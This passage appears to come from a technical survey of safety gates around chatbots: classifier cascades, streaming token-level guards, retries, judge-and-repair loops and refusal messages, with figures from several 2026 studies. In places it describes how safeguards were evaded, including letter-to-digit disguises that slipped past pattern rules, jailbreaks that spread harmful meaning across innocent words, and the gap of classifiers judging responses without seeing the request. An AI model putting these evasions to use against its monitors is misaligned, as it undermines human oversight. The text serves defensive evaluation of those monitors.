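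Part of that mismatch comes from the labels, because two of the four prompt collections use "malicious" to mean prompt injection, which need not ask for anything harmful. Results from the team's classifiers are more direct evidence that checking the draft response helps. Four of the five classifiers were wrong in more than half of the cases they flagged when given only the prompt. With the response added, 58% to 64% of their flags were correct. The comparison somewhat favours including the response, because the team had trained the classifiers on prompts and responses together.

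A gate can use this by letting the model draft an answer to a doubtful request and then checking the draft. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested such a gate with 970 prompts. Of these, 520 came from AdvBench, a set of openly harmful instructions, and 450 from XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones with similar vocabulary. The chatbot was a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers compared three configurations:

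- The chatbot had no gate.
- Jev scored each request, and the gate blocked it at 0.5 or more.
- Jev scored each request, and the gate released the chatbot's answer if the score was below 0.3 and blocked the request at 0.9 or more. In between, the chatbot drafted an answer, Jev scored the draft, and the gate blocked it at 0.5 or more.

The extra step can let through an acceptable answer to a question that the single gate would block. Jev gave the question "What is suicide?" a score of 0.59, so the single gate blocked it. The tiered gate let the chatbot draft an answer, which scored 0.03, so the user would have received it.

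| | No gate | Single gate | Tiered gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench prompts answered | 67.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | 89.0% | 7.5% | 18.5% |
| All harmful prompts answered | 73.2% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 1.2% | 10.8% | 4.0% |

The tiered gate refused 17 fewer safe prompts than the single gate but answered 23 more harmful ones. Which gate is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. The choice would have looked easy from the single gate's AdvBench results alone, because those prompts are so blatantly harmful that Jev gave them an average score of 0.98.

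Checking the drafts contributed surprisingly little. Jev reviewed 79 drafts and blocked 13. One of the researchers read all 13 and found that seven were harmful and six were safe. The safe ones included an answer to "How do I stage a massacre for a TV show?", which the single gate had let through. Jev blocked 7 of the 36 drafts written for harmful prompts (19%) and 6 of the 43 written for safe ones (14%). Some of the 36 may have been harmless, but the two rates are still very close for a check meant to tell harmful drafts from safe ones.

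If the gate had released all 79 drafts, it would have worked like a single gate with a threshold of 0.9. Cognetti and Krishnamachari calculated that the system would then answer 6.5% of harmful prompts and refuse 1.6% of safe ones. So the higher blocking threshold accounts for the whole drop in refusals, and reviewing the drafts added some refusals back. "What is suicide?" would also have passed a single gate at 0.9.

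A fairer comparison holds wrongful refusals equal. A single gate with its threshold moved to 0.765 also refused 4.0% of safe prompts, and it answered 4.6% of harmful ones, compared with 5.6% for the tiered gate. Retuning all three of the tiered gate's thresholds lowered the share of harmful prompts it answered to 3.9%, about five fewer out of 720 than the single gate, with only 3.0% of prompts needing a review.

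Even this small lead may come from tuning and testing on the same prompts. When the researchers chose thresholds on 60% of the data and tested them on the rest, both designs answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of safe ones. The best tiered gate in the tuning data had an empty band, so it reviewed no drafts. Both gates also exceeded the 10% limit on safe refusals used in tuning, but with about 100 safe prompts in the test portion, this could easily happen by chance.

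The researchers counted a response as "answered" if it contained none of 14 refusal phrases, so the count can include harmless answers. When they read 40 of the ungated chatbot's answers to harmful prompts, six were safe. This way of counting probably puts the tiered gate at the greatest disadvantage, because that gate is designed to release harmless answers to suspicious requests.

Jev also reviewed drafts without seeing the requests, an arrangement that attackers exploited in Anthropic's early classifiers. It gave 0.80 to an explanation of how to choke someone, which reads differently when the question was about judo. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against checking drafts in general, but it does show that a team should compare a tiered gate with a well-tuned single threshold before building the gate.

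### Cascades

Jev did both checks in that experiment. In most cascades, the first check is much cheaper than the second.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a cascade for requests that might help with cyberattacks. The first check is a probe on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to classify the request. The cascade then applies two thresholds to the probe's score s:

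$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & s\le\tau_1\\ \text{ask a language model} & \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & s\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

Kramár and colleagues searched over pairs of thresholds because they found it too restrictive to place the two at equal distances on either side of the probe's ordinary cut-off. Chow's rule gives a reason to expect a lopsided band, since in the example above the band extends 0.04 below the single threshold and 0.75 above it.

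When the probe passed 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Flash wrongly flagged more of the harmless security questions that resemble attacks (14.1%, against 6.7% for the probe), while the probe missed more of the attacks disguised as stories (42.5%, against 20.7% for Flash). Passing on more requests lowered the error rate at first but then raised it, as expected when the second check also makes mistakes.

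Kramár and colleagues also report beating Flash alone at about one fiftieth of its cost. This is hard to reconcile with the 8% figure, because handling 8% of requests should cost about 8% as much unless those requests are unusually short. The two results may come from different settings. Most of the error bars overlap, so the ranking of the settings is uncertain. The error rate is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. Google uses the probes in Gemini, but the results for the cascade come from test sets and cover only requests, not responses.

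Anthropic's cascade works differently because its lightweight first check cannot block. The check can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users, and Anthropic set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. But an attack that scores below the threshold never reaches the stronger classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives figures for four successive systems. Costs are relative to the oldest:

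| System | Traffic escalated | Computing cost | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | None | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One exchange classifier | None | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | About 10% | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a classifier | About 5.5% | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

In the third system, the small classifier is about a third of the size of the larger one but uses about 77% of the compute, because it runs on every exchange. Replacing it with a probe removes most of that compute. The fourth system also keeps the probe's raw score when it escalates an exchange, and bases the verdict on a weighted average of 55% probe score and 45% classifier score. The average is more reliable than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

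Anthropic measured the fourth system's refusals on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. In a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500, or 0.05%. More than 99% of the escalated exchanges would therefore go through. Nobody has reported how many of the refusals were wrong, so 0.05% is only an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly blocked.

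The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's earlier classifiers. But in its own table, the oldest system refused only 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it. The large gain is a reduction in computation. The security figures also rest on very few discoveries, with one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the one before. One or two more discoveries on the final system would erase the difference.

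### Human review

A person can also do the second check. The reviewer might be a moderator employed by the operator or a contractor, a specialist such as a chemist, or a manager at the company that uses the chatbot. Reviewers can find out things that aren't in the request or the draft, such as whether a customer really works at a hospital.

Human review is much slower than automated checks. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, Prompt Guard took about 44 milliseconds per text, Jev 191 milliseconds and GPT-5.5 almost four seconds. A human reviewer has to open the case, read the conversation and apply the policy. If that takes one minute, a service that escalated 5.5% of a million daily exchanges would need 55,000 minutes of review a day, or about 115 eight-hour shifts. Users would also have to wait for a reviewer to become free, which could take hours at night.

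Someone chatting with a bot expects an answer in seconds and will usually leave or rephrase the question long before a human reviewer responds. Human review makes more sense when the delay does little damage and the action is hard to undo, as when an AI agent is about to publish a web page or email every customer. Netresearch's "require approval" verdict suits such actions. Human review also means that a stranger reads the conversation, which someone asking about suicide or an abusive partner may very much not want.

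A chat service can instead let the gate decide at once and have people review a selection of logged cases afterwards. This is too late to help the user concerned, but it can reveal a badly placed threshold or a rule that nobody can apply consistently. Nakamura and colleagues suggest selecting cases on which models disagree, then using what the reviewers learn to rewrite the rules. Their procedure starts with a small random sample. A gate's operator would need one too, because models that miss the same harmful texts will agree on them, and selecting by disagreement alone would never send those texts to review.

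Human verdicts need checking as much as a classifier's. Two people used the same guidelines to label 1,050 of the responses that Mishra and colleagues collected. One marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. If a gate relied on one of these reviewers, the choice between them would matter about as much as a change of threshold.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that three language models given a detailed policy reached unanimous verdicts more often than three human annotators did. One recurring human mistake was to file a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, when asked whether it also counted as non-violent crime. Annotators need retraining whenever the policy changes, while a model can be given the new version each time. Unanimous verdicts can still be wrong, since three models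 can all misread a policy in the same way. It is therefore sensible to compare the available reviewers' error rates on the operator's own doubtful cases, along with their costs and delays, using the formula for a fallible check.

Some operators avoid a second check for ambiguous cases. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRF*, describe a model that the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu uses to re-examine accounts flagged by an older system. The model sorts the accounts into black (risky), white (harmless) and grey, and acts only when it is very confident that an account is black or white. The older system's decision stands for the rest.

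Wu and colleagues tried to find a score above which a "grey" verdict would be right 95% of the time. No model they tested could meet that standard for more than 19.2% of the grey accounts, and they concluded that operators should send such cases elsewhere rather than look for a better threshold. Sending cases elsewhere is easier for Xiaohongshu than for a chatbot, because an account can keep its current status while the company decides. A chatbot has a user waiting and a draft that nobody has approved, so its operator has to choose in advance whether to release, block or more cautiously rewrite a draft that is still doubtful after the last check.

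## Pausing or stopping a response while it is being written

A chatbot that writes 40 tokens a second needs 15 seconds for a 600-token answer. If the gate holds the answer until the whole draft has been checked, the user sees nothing for at least 15 seconds. If the service shows the answer as the model writes it, the user can start reading at once but may see part of a bad answer before the gate stops it.

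F5, a networking and security company, documents a product that collects the full response before checking it, even when the model's provider streams it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes Amazon's default "synchronous" mode, in which the service holds back one or more chunks of text at a time and checks them before sending them on. The answer therefore arrives in bursts, with a short delay before each. For agents, the gate checks every 50 characters unless the developer changes the interval, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*. A longer interval means fewer checks and larger bursts.

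Amazon and Microsoft also offer an asynchronous mode, which sends the text immediately and checks it in the background. Microsoft's version adds no delay, but the warning can come about 1,000 characters after the offending passage, when the user may have already read another long paragraph.

### Checking every token

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard that scores a response after every token. It is a companion to HaloGuard 1.0, the same company's guard for requests, and uses the same constitution. The new guard is meant to catch responses that become harmful partway through, such as a reply to a harmless question about pesticide toxicity that turns into instructions for making a poison after several paragraphs.

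HaloGuard 2.0 reads a short statement of the policy, then the user's request, then the response. It uses the request only as context and does not score it. After each token t of the response, it converts its internal state h_t into a probability that the response so far is unsafe:

$$p_t=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_t+b)_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Training determines the values of W and b. The state after token 50 depends only on the policy, the request and the first 50 tokens, so later text doesn't change it. One pass through the response therefore gives a verdict on every prefix, meaning the response up to a given token. When the chatbot adds a token, the guard only has to process that token.

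The gate stops the response at the first token where

$$p_t\ge 0.975\quad\text{or}\quad \min(p_{t-1},p_t)\ge 0.70$$

If the scores are 0.10, 0.74, 0.30, 0.72 and 0.81, the gate does not stop the response at the 0.74, because the next score is low, but does stop it at the 0.81. A single score of 0.98 would have stopped the response immediately, which matters for harmful answers that are only a word or two long.

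On 12,347 responses from six public test sets, the guard caught 80.5% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 14.3% of the safe ones. Many of the safe responses answer alarming questions, so the false-positive rate should be lower in ordinary traffic. Its average F1 score was 83.6, about the same as the best Qwen3Guard models that read the complete response, which have at least five times as many parameters.

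That average may overstate how well the guard performs. The developers chose the two thresholds using the test sets, although the score fell only to 83.3 when they chose them on half of the data and tested on the other half. They also studied the guard's mistakes on the same six sets and wrote new training examples to correct them. They removed copies of test items, but the guard was still trained on the kinds of cases that these tests contain.

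The report's headline speed, 0.37 milliseconds per token, is an average over a batch of responses. One graphics processor took 23.7 milliseconds to score the next token of 64 responses at once, and 0.37 is that time divided by 64. The average is a good measure of the processor time used per token, but each response still waits about 24 milliseconds for each score. The guard can therefore keep up with a chatbot that writes about 42 tokens a second, but a faster chatbot would have to wait for the guard.

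### Reading the response instead of the request

The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 mostly judged the request. In its training data, 98% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well without processing much of the response.

The developers showed this with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same request, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. When it flagged a harmful response, it typically did so about 40 tokens before the harm began.

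To correct this, the developers wrote 106,043 more responses, pairing every safe answer with a harmful answer to the same request. About half of the harmful answers began safely. Training a copy of the guard on these examples made it take the answers into account but lowered its overall scores, so the developers released a model whose weights were the average of the original's and the copy's. Average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%.

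Averaging has a drawback for streaming in particular. In an earlier round of the same work, the retrained copy caught 72.6% of harm that began partway through a response, while the average of the two models caught only 47.6%. The average scored higher on the six standard tests (81.0 against 76.3), where most harmful answers are probably harmful from the start. An operator worried about answers that become harmful later might prefer the retrained copy despite its lower test score.

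Unless the service delays the display slightly, users will see some harmful text even when a response is successfully stopped. Suppose the service holds back the latest 40 tokens. At 40 tokens a second, the user waits one extra second at the start and then reads at the normal speed. If the guard fires within 40 tokens of the start of the harmful text, the user sees none of it. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer like this for the most serious policies.

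### Qwen3Guard's streaming version

Qwen3Guard-Stream also scores every token, using the same three labels as the full-text version. It differs from HaloGuard mainly in how its developers worked out where harm begins in the training examples.

According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team cut each harmful response off after successive tokens and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the completed responses were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate for the point where the original response turned unsafe. Another model then read only the text up to that token and had to classify it as already unsafe. The team added this step because models can continue a harmless opening in a harmful way, which would make the opening appear unsafe.

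The gate acts when two tokens in a row are classified as unsafe (or as controversial, if the operator chooses). The streaming version scores about two F1 points below the full-text version, which the team attributes to judging incomplete text, but it needs far less computation during generation. If an operator ran the full-text guard on everything written so far after every 32 tokens, a 1,024-token response would require 32 checks. The guard would process 16,896 tokens in total, 16.5 times the length of the response, whereas the streaming version processes each token once.

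The team also tested whether the guard flags responses at the right moment. People marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 responses, and the guard's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of these responses, so a guard that stopped every response in its first sentence would have scored higher than Qwen3Guard on this test.

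Some evidence suggests that Qwen3Guard stops too early. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the exact token where harm began in 300 responses. The largest streaming Qwen3Guard and another guard trained on labelled tokens both tended to stop before that point. Fang and colleagues think these guards react to single words, such as the name of a weapon. They were promoting a rival method and picked responses in which the harm was easy to locate. Their result is still compatible with the 86% figure, because stopping early barely lowers a guard's score in a test where most of the harm starts immediately.

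### Why repeated checks multiply false alarms

A guard that checks every token has a new chance to make a mistake at every token. If f is the chance of a false alarm on each token, and false alarms are independent of one another, the chance that the gate wrongly stops a safe response of T tokens is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

| False-alarm rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
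| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63.2% |

A guard that correctly passes 99.9% of safe tokens would wrongly stop most long answers. To wrongly stop no more than 1% of 1,000-token answers, it must raise no more than one false alarm per 100,000 tokens. The formula also applies when the guard checks chunks instead of single tokens. A 5,000-character answer gets 100 checks at Amazon's default interval for agents, which is 50 characters, and ten at an interval of 500 characters.

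In practice, false alarms tend to cluster rather than occur independently, because whatever triggers a false alarm at one token, such as an alarming subject, is usually still there at the next. Suppose that in every hundred 1,000-token responses, a guard gives 100 false alarms in one response and none in the other 99. Its average false-alarm rate is 0.001 per token. By the formula, the gate would stop 63% of responses at that rate, but it actually stops 1%.

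HaloGuard's errors cluster in this way. In an intermediate version, 37.4% of the wrongful stops came within the first three tokens of the response. If every token carried the same small risk, the first three tokens of a 300-token answer would account for about 1%. At the first token, when the guard had little input except the request, the average score was 0.59 for safe responses it ended up flagging and 0.24 for other safe responses.

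An operator should therefore count wrongful stops per response, since an estimate multiplied from a per-token rate can be far off. Because wrongful stops cluster, they also affect some users repeatedly, while others may never see one. A nurse who asks about overdose thresholds, for example, may lose one answer after another.

The usual remedy is to stop a response only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent and occur at a rate of 0.001 per token, requiring two in a row cuts the chance of wrongly stopping a 1,000-token response from 63% to about 0.1%. The rule does little about subjects that the guard misclassifies, however. In the clustered example, a response with 100 false alarms almost certainly contains two in a row, so the rule would still stop about 1% of responses.

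Waiting for more alarms also lets more text through, and a harmful answer can end before there are enough alarms to stop it. HaloGuard's multilingual version stops only after three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, so it cannot stop a harmful answer of one or two tokens. The English version's rule about a single score of 0.975 is meant to cover such cases.

### Predicting where a response is heading

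A guard can also try to stop an answer before harmful content appears. Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard to predict how harmful the finished response is likely to be, given the text so far. Their example is an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". Because it contains no instructions yet, a guard that detects only harm already present may let it continue. StreamGuard should give it a high harm score.

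To create the training scores, the team had four language models each write four continuations of a partial response. A guard model gave each of the 16 finished texts a harm score between 0 and 1, and the average became the target for that prefix:

$$\hat v_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16}\text{harm}\bigl(\text{request},\ \text{first } t \text{ tokens}+\text{continuation}_m\bigr)$$

If 12 of the continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. The Qwen team also generated continuations but did not mark a token as the start of harm if the text up to that point was still acceptable. StreamGuard has no such check, so it can act earlier.

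These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter versions of the two guards:

| | Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict mode) | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on responses | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| Harmful responses stopped by the end of the marked sentence | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Harmful responses never stopped | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Safe responses wrongly flagged (XSTest) | 4.6% | 4.5% |

The second and third rows come from the Qwen team's timing test, which uses 813 harmful responses. The test counts an early stop as on time, so a guard that stopped every response at the first token would get a perfect score. The improvement is credible because the last row shows that StreamGuard did not achieve it by flagging more safe responses. This did not hold at every model size. StreamGuard's 3-billion-parameter model flagged 6.0% of the safe responses, compared with 4.9% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model.

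The guards in the team's speed tests took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The fastest took about a quarter of the time that an 8-billion-parameter chatbot needs to write a token, and the slowest took nearly as long as the chatbot. Most of the extra computation happens in training. Scoring every prefix of a 200-token response would require generating 3,200 continuations, but the team could skip most of them because scoring roughly every eighth token gave the same average F1.

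The forecast depends on which model writes the continuations. When they came only from a small Llama model, StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of harmful responses on time and flagged 5.2% of safe ones. With only a small Qwen model, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. An operator's own chatbot may be much safer than either model and might have finished the sentence about the bomb with a refusal. StreamGuard would then cut off an answer that would have been harmless.

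### A second look at what comes next

In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) also consider what a streaming guard misses by judging a response before it is complete. The guard may block the phrase "how to overdose" at its last word, although the next sentence would have shown that the answer was about prevention. Some jailbreaks benefit from the same limitation because they spread the harmful meaning over words that look innocent individually.

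FreoStream adds a second check to a small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. When the guard flags a token, a second model writes a summary of what the response will probably go on to say, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict. The gate stops the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe". Wang and colleagues also retrained the guard itself to recognise jailbreaks better. They tested the system on responses from two chatbots:

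| | GPT-4o: acceptable requests refused | GPT-4o: jailbreaks that succeeded | DeepSeek-R1: acceptable requests refused | DeepSeek-R1: jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 28.37% | 17.18% | 19.38% | 8.60% |
| Retrained guard, no second check | 28.71% | 12.03% | 20.87% | 6.46% |
| Retrained guard with second check | 7.20% | 12.51% | 9.37% | 6.35% |

The second check accounts for the entire fall in wrongful refusals. It has almost no effect on jailbreaks, where the improvement comes from retraining. Refusal rates are high because the test questions are deliberately borderline. Some training examples came from the same family of questions as one of the four test sets, but refusals of GPT-4o's answers also fell by roughly half or more on the other three.

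A larger guard would have achieved much of this without a second check. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream refused 11.41% of the acceptable requests with GPT-4o and 11.27% with DeepSeek-R1, though it let through more jailbreaks than FreoStream did. FreoStream's advantage is that its models have only 0.6 billion parameters each.

FreoStream runs two copies of the second model, each of which can write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning per check. Wang and colleagues found the total delay comparable to that of the original guard because the copies work alongside it, though they list added delay among the system's limitations. The chatbot keeps writing during each check. At 40 tokens a second, it writes another 120 tokens during a three-second check, and the service must either hold these back or show them. The jailbreak figures measure whether an attack succeeded, not how much the user saw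 in the meantime.

### What users see

The simplest result of stopping a response midway is an incomplete answer. When Microsoft's service filters out part of a response, it includes the code "content_filter" in the data it sends to the developer's app. The app can then display an explanation. Otherwise, the user sees only a partial answer and may blame the connection.

The code that marks a response as stopped by the filter may sometimes be missing. In *Why does the chat completion API response stop early*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Eley (2024) reported that answers stopped short when the asynchronous filter was on but were complete in the default mode. The short answers came with the code "stop", which normally means that the model has finished, so an app could not have told the user that anything was missing. This is one developer's report about chats that drew on custom data,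 and the cause could have been a software fault.

According to OpenAI's help page, its monitoring can pause a chat in which an AI agent is carrying out a task. The user opens a list of findings, compares them with what they asked for and what the agent has done, and in some cases can let the chat continue. The monitoring stays on and can pause the chat again. OpenAI ends some chats outright. When a chat is paused, the user is in effect a second check, which makes sense if the worry is that an agent has strayed from its instructions but would be useless against a user who wanted the harmful result.

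When the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 block a chat, Anthropic suggests that the user rephrase the message, add context or continue with an older model.

With asynchronous checking, users may see text that then disappears. Microsoft can stop the stream when its filter finds a violation, but it cannot take back the 1,000 or so characters it may already have sent. The app has to delete them from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied them. Deleting the passage keeps it out of the saved conversation, where the user could return to it or share it, but its disappearance shows the user exactly which part of the answer triggered the gate.

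## Discarding a response: new attempts, repairs and refusal messages

When a gate rejects a draft, the service can ask the model for another, have a model repair the draft, or show the user a refusal message. Asking for another draft is the simplest option to build, because the service only has to resend the request and run the gate on the result.

### Trying again

A language model generates text partly at random, so the same request can produce different drafts. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found many near-identical prompts in chat logs, some exact duplicates, that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. If the operator has turned the randomness off, a second attempt will be almost the same as the first, so there is little point in making one.

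Let Z be the share of the model's drafts for a given request that pass the gate, and let p(y) be the probability that the model writes draft y. If the service keeps trying until a draft passes, the probability that the user receives y is

$$p_{\text{released}}(y)=\begin{cases}p(y)/Z & \text{if } y \text{ passes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the model writes a short acceptable answer 15% of the time, a long acceptable answer 5% of the time and an unacceptable one 80% of the time. The probability of an acceptable answer, Z, is then 0.2, and users receive the short answer 75% of the time and the long one 25% of the time. Trying again removes the unacceptable drafts but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the acceptable ones, so the short answer is still three times as likely as the long one.

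The expected number of attempts is 1/Z, which is five in this example. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − Z)^k, so three attempts fail 51% of the time. The service would need 14 attempts for a 95% chance of success. If each draft takes 15 seconds, five attempts take 75 seconds. Few users would wait that long, so most services need a limit on attempts.

An operator can easily overestimate how often a second attempt will work, because Z, the probability that a draft passes, varies between requests. Suppose that 95 requests in 100 have a Z of 0.99 and the other five have a Z of 0.2. About 95% of first drafts pass, but only about 35% of second attempts do, because most of the failed first drafts come from the five difficult requests.

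New attempts also give harmful drafts more chances to get past the gate. If a share h of drafts are harmful, and the gate misses a share m of those and wrongly blocks a share f of the acceptable ones, the harmful share of the drafts it releases is

$$\frac{h\,m}{h\,m+(1-h)(1-f)}$$

The limit on attempts affects safety as well as delay. Suppose 80% of the drafts for a request are harmful, and the gate catches 90% of the harmful ones and never blocks an acceptable one. The user then sees a harmful draft 8% of the time with one attempt, 18% with up to three, and 29% if the service continues until a draft passes.

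Users can make new attempts too. Kireyev found that some persistent users sent requests again after the model had refused them. If a gate misses 2% of harmful drafts, and its mistakes are independent, someone who sends the same request 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A service can reduce this risk by limiting how often one account can repeat a blocked request.

Changing the prompt between attempts can work much better than repeating it. If an added instruction such as "leave out the customer's address" raised Z, the chance that an attempt passes, from 0.2 to 0.8, three attempts would all fail only 0.8% of the time. The instruction has to identify the problem, so the gate must output more than a score.

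### Repairing the draft

A judge-and-repair loop makes that report part of the design. Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues (2027), in *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, built one to remove stereotypes and discrimination from answers. One language model writes the answer, a second judges it, and a third rewrites it if the judge finds a problem.

The judge checks the answer against 15 guidelines that the team adapted from published OpenAI and Anthropic policies. If the answer breaks any, the judge lists them, quotes the offending phrase or sentence and gives a reason. The rewriter receives this feedback, the user's request, the current answer and all earlier rejected versions, so it can avoid repeating them. The judge then checks the rewritten answer, and the loop continues until it finds no violations.

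To get difficult test cases, the team started with 360 prompts about characteristics such as age, disability and nationality. It had a model rewrite each prompt up to four times to draw out a biased answer, and kept the 262 that succeeded. The team then tried every combination of GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the three roles:

| Writer | Judge | Rewriter | Violations found | Average rounds | Most rounds |
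|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | Claude | 221 | 1.37 | 5 |
| GPT | Claude | Claude | 368 | 1.70 | 3 |
| GPT | Claude | GPT | 398 | 1.76 | 5 |
| Claude | Claude | GPT | 445 | 1.74 | 10 |
| GPT | GPT | Claude | 613 | 2.10 | 40 |
| GPT | GPT | GPT | 621 | 2.20 | 9 |
| Claude | GPT | Claude | 675 | 2.15 | 7 |
| Claude | GPT | GPT | 1,763 | 4.03 | 144 |

The choice of judge explains the results better than whether the models came from one family or two, which is the difference Parziale and colleagues emphasise. Each of the four combinations with GPT as judge found more violations than any of the four with Claude. The experiment can't show which judge was right, because nobody compared the verdicts with human ones.

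The team reports 100% compliance because every answer eventually passed. But the loop had no limit on rounds and stopped only when the judge passed an answer, so any run that finished had to score 100%. A judge that makes occasional mistakes will also pass a bad answer if it checks enough versions. If it misses a violation 5% of the time, independently in each round, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 rounds.

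The team told the rewriter to preserve the user's intent but did not measure whether the final answers were still useful. An answer with almost no content would break none of the guidelines. The most frequently broken guideline forbids evaluating a person by "sensitive attributes, personal traits, or social behavior". Read literally, it would rule out a job reference that calls someone patient and good with customers, and a rewriter could satisfy it by removing the information an employer wants.

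The judge also never sees the request. The team wanted it to assess the answer without being influenced by the context, but an answer like "Yes, the second one" could be harmless or discriminatory depending on the question. Attackers exploited the same gap in Anthropic's early classifiers.

In the worst case, a single answer took 144 rounds and close to 290 model calls. Parziale and colleagues recommend limiting the number of rounds in real services. With a limit of five, three of the eight combinations would have finished every case, and the others would have needed a fallback for some answers. An operator considering such a loop should have people compare the original and repaired answers, and should count cases that reach the limit as failures.

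### Replacing the draft by rule

Enmo Safety, the gate built at Intel, replaces a risky procedural draft with a short refusal and a safe alternative. It doesn't generate a second draft, so the user doesn't have to wait for one.

Khan and colleagues tested the whole system, which also adds safety instructions to the prompt and uses "spotlighting", meaning that it marks outside documents as data so that the model won't follow instructions inside them. These are the shares of 225 attack prompts that drew an unsafe response:

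| Model | No safeguards | Spotlighting only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 11.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 9.8% | 3.6% |

The improvement over no safeguards was statistically significant only for MAI Code and Gemma, the two models that gave unsafe responses most often without safeguards. Even those results are tentative, because the team ran each test once and did not correct for making 18 comparisons.

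The replacement rule probably contributed little. It can act only on requests that the pattern-matching rules flag, and the models handled flagged attacks no more safely than unflagged ones. Khan and colleagues attribute the benefit to the added instructions and the spotlighting.

The pattern rules flagged 5.3% of harmless prompts. The gate replaced the answers to at most that share, because it replaces an answer only if the flagged prompt also has a high enough score and a procedural draft. The team did not publish a separate false-positive rate for the replacement rule.

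Looking for procedures also misses a large class of harmful responses. In an early test on Claude Haiku 4.5, all the harmful responses that got through were persuasive political misinformation or unlicensed professional advice presented as fiction. A false political post written in ordinary paragraphs contains no numbered steps, code or quantities, so the rule would release it.

One part of the system made some attacks more successful. When the pattern rules found nothing suspicious, the system sent the model a message saying that it had detected no sign of harm and that the model should complete the task. Requests that disguised words by replacing letters with digits got past the rules and triggered this message. With these disguised requests, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 16% of harmful tool-using tasks and MAI Code completed 28%, compared with none and 12% without safeguards. There were only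 25 such tasks, so 16% is four of them.

Rewording the message so that it no longer implied the request was safe reduced those figures to 0% and 8%. The rewording also made all four models in a follow-up test refuse harmless tool-using tasks more often. A gate's failure to find a match is weak evidence that a request is safe, so it is a mistake to present that result to the model as a sign of safety.

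### What the refusal message contains

A blocked user sees only the message, so its wording largely determines what they do next. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot how to open a tenant's locked room. The service could answer in several ways:

| Style | Possible message |
|---|---|
| Fixed text | I can't help with that. |
| Stated reason | I can't explain how to get past the lock, because entering without the tenant's agreement may be illegal. |
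| Partial answer | An explanation of how landlords arrange access and what counts as an emergency, with nothing about locks |
| Referral | A housing advice service can tell you what notice you have to give. |

A fixed refusal message is the easiest to test and translate, and it can't introduce new harmful content, but it gives honest users no idea what to change. A message that gives a specific reason helps both honest users and attackers rephrase their requests. The UK testers who broke through GPT-5.6's safeguards had live feedback on the classifiers' labels, and a detailed refusal message would give ordinary attackers a weaker version of that feedback.

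In July 2024, the GOV.UK Chat team considered telling users which rules a generated answer had broken, but chose one general message for every case, according to its design record, *Output guardrails*. The team was working to a deadline for a live pilot and acknowledged that these messages would not at first meet the design standard of the rest of the service.

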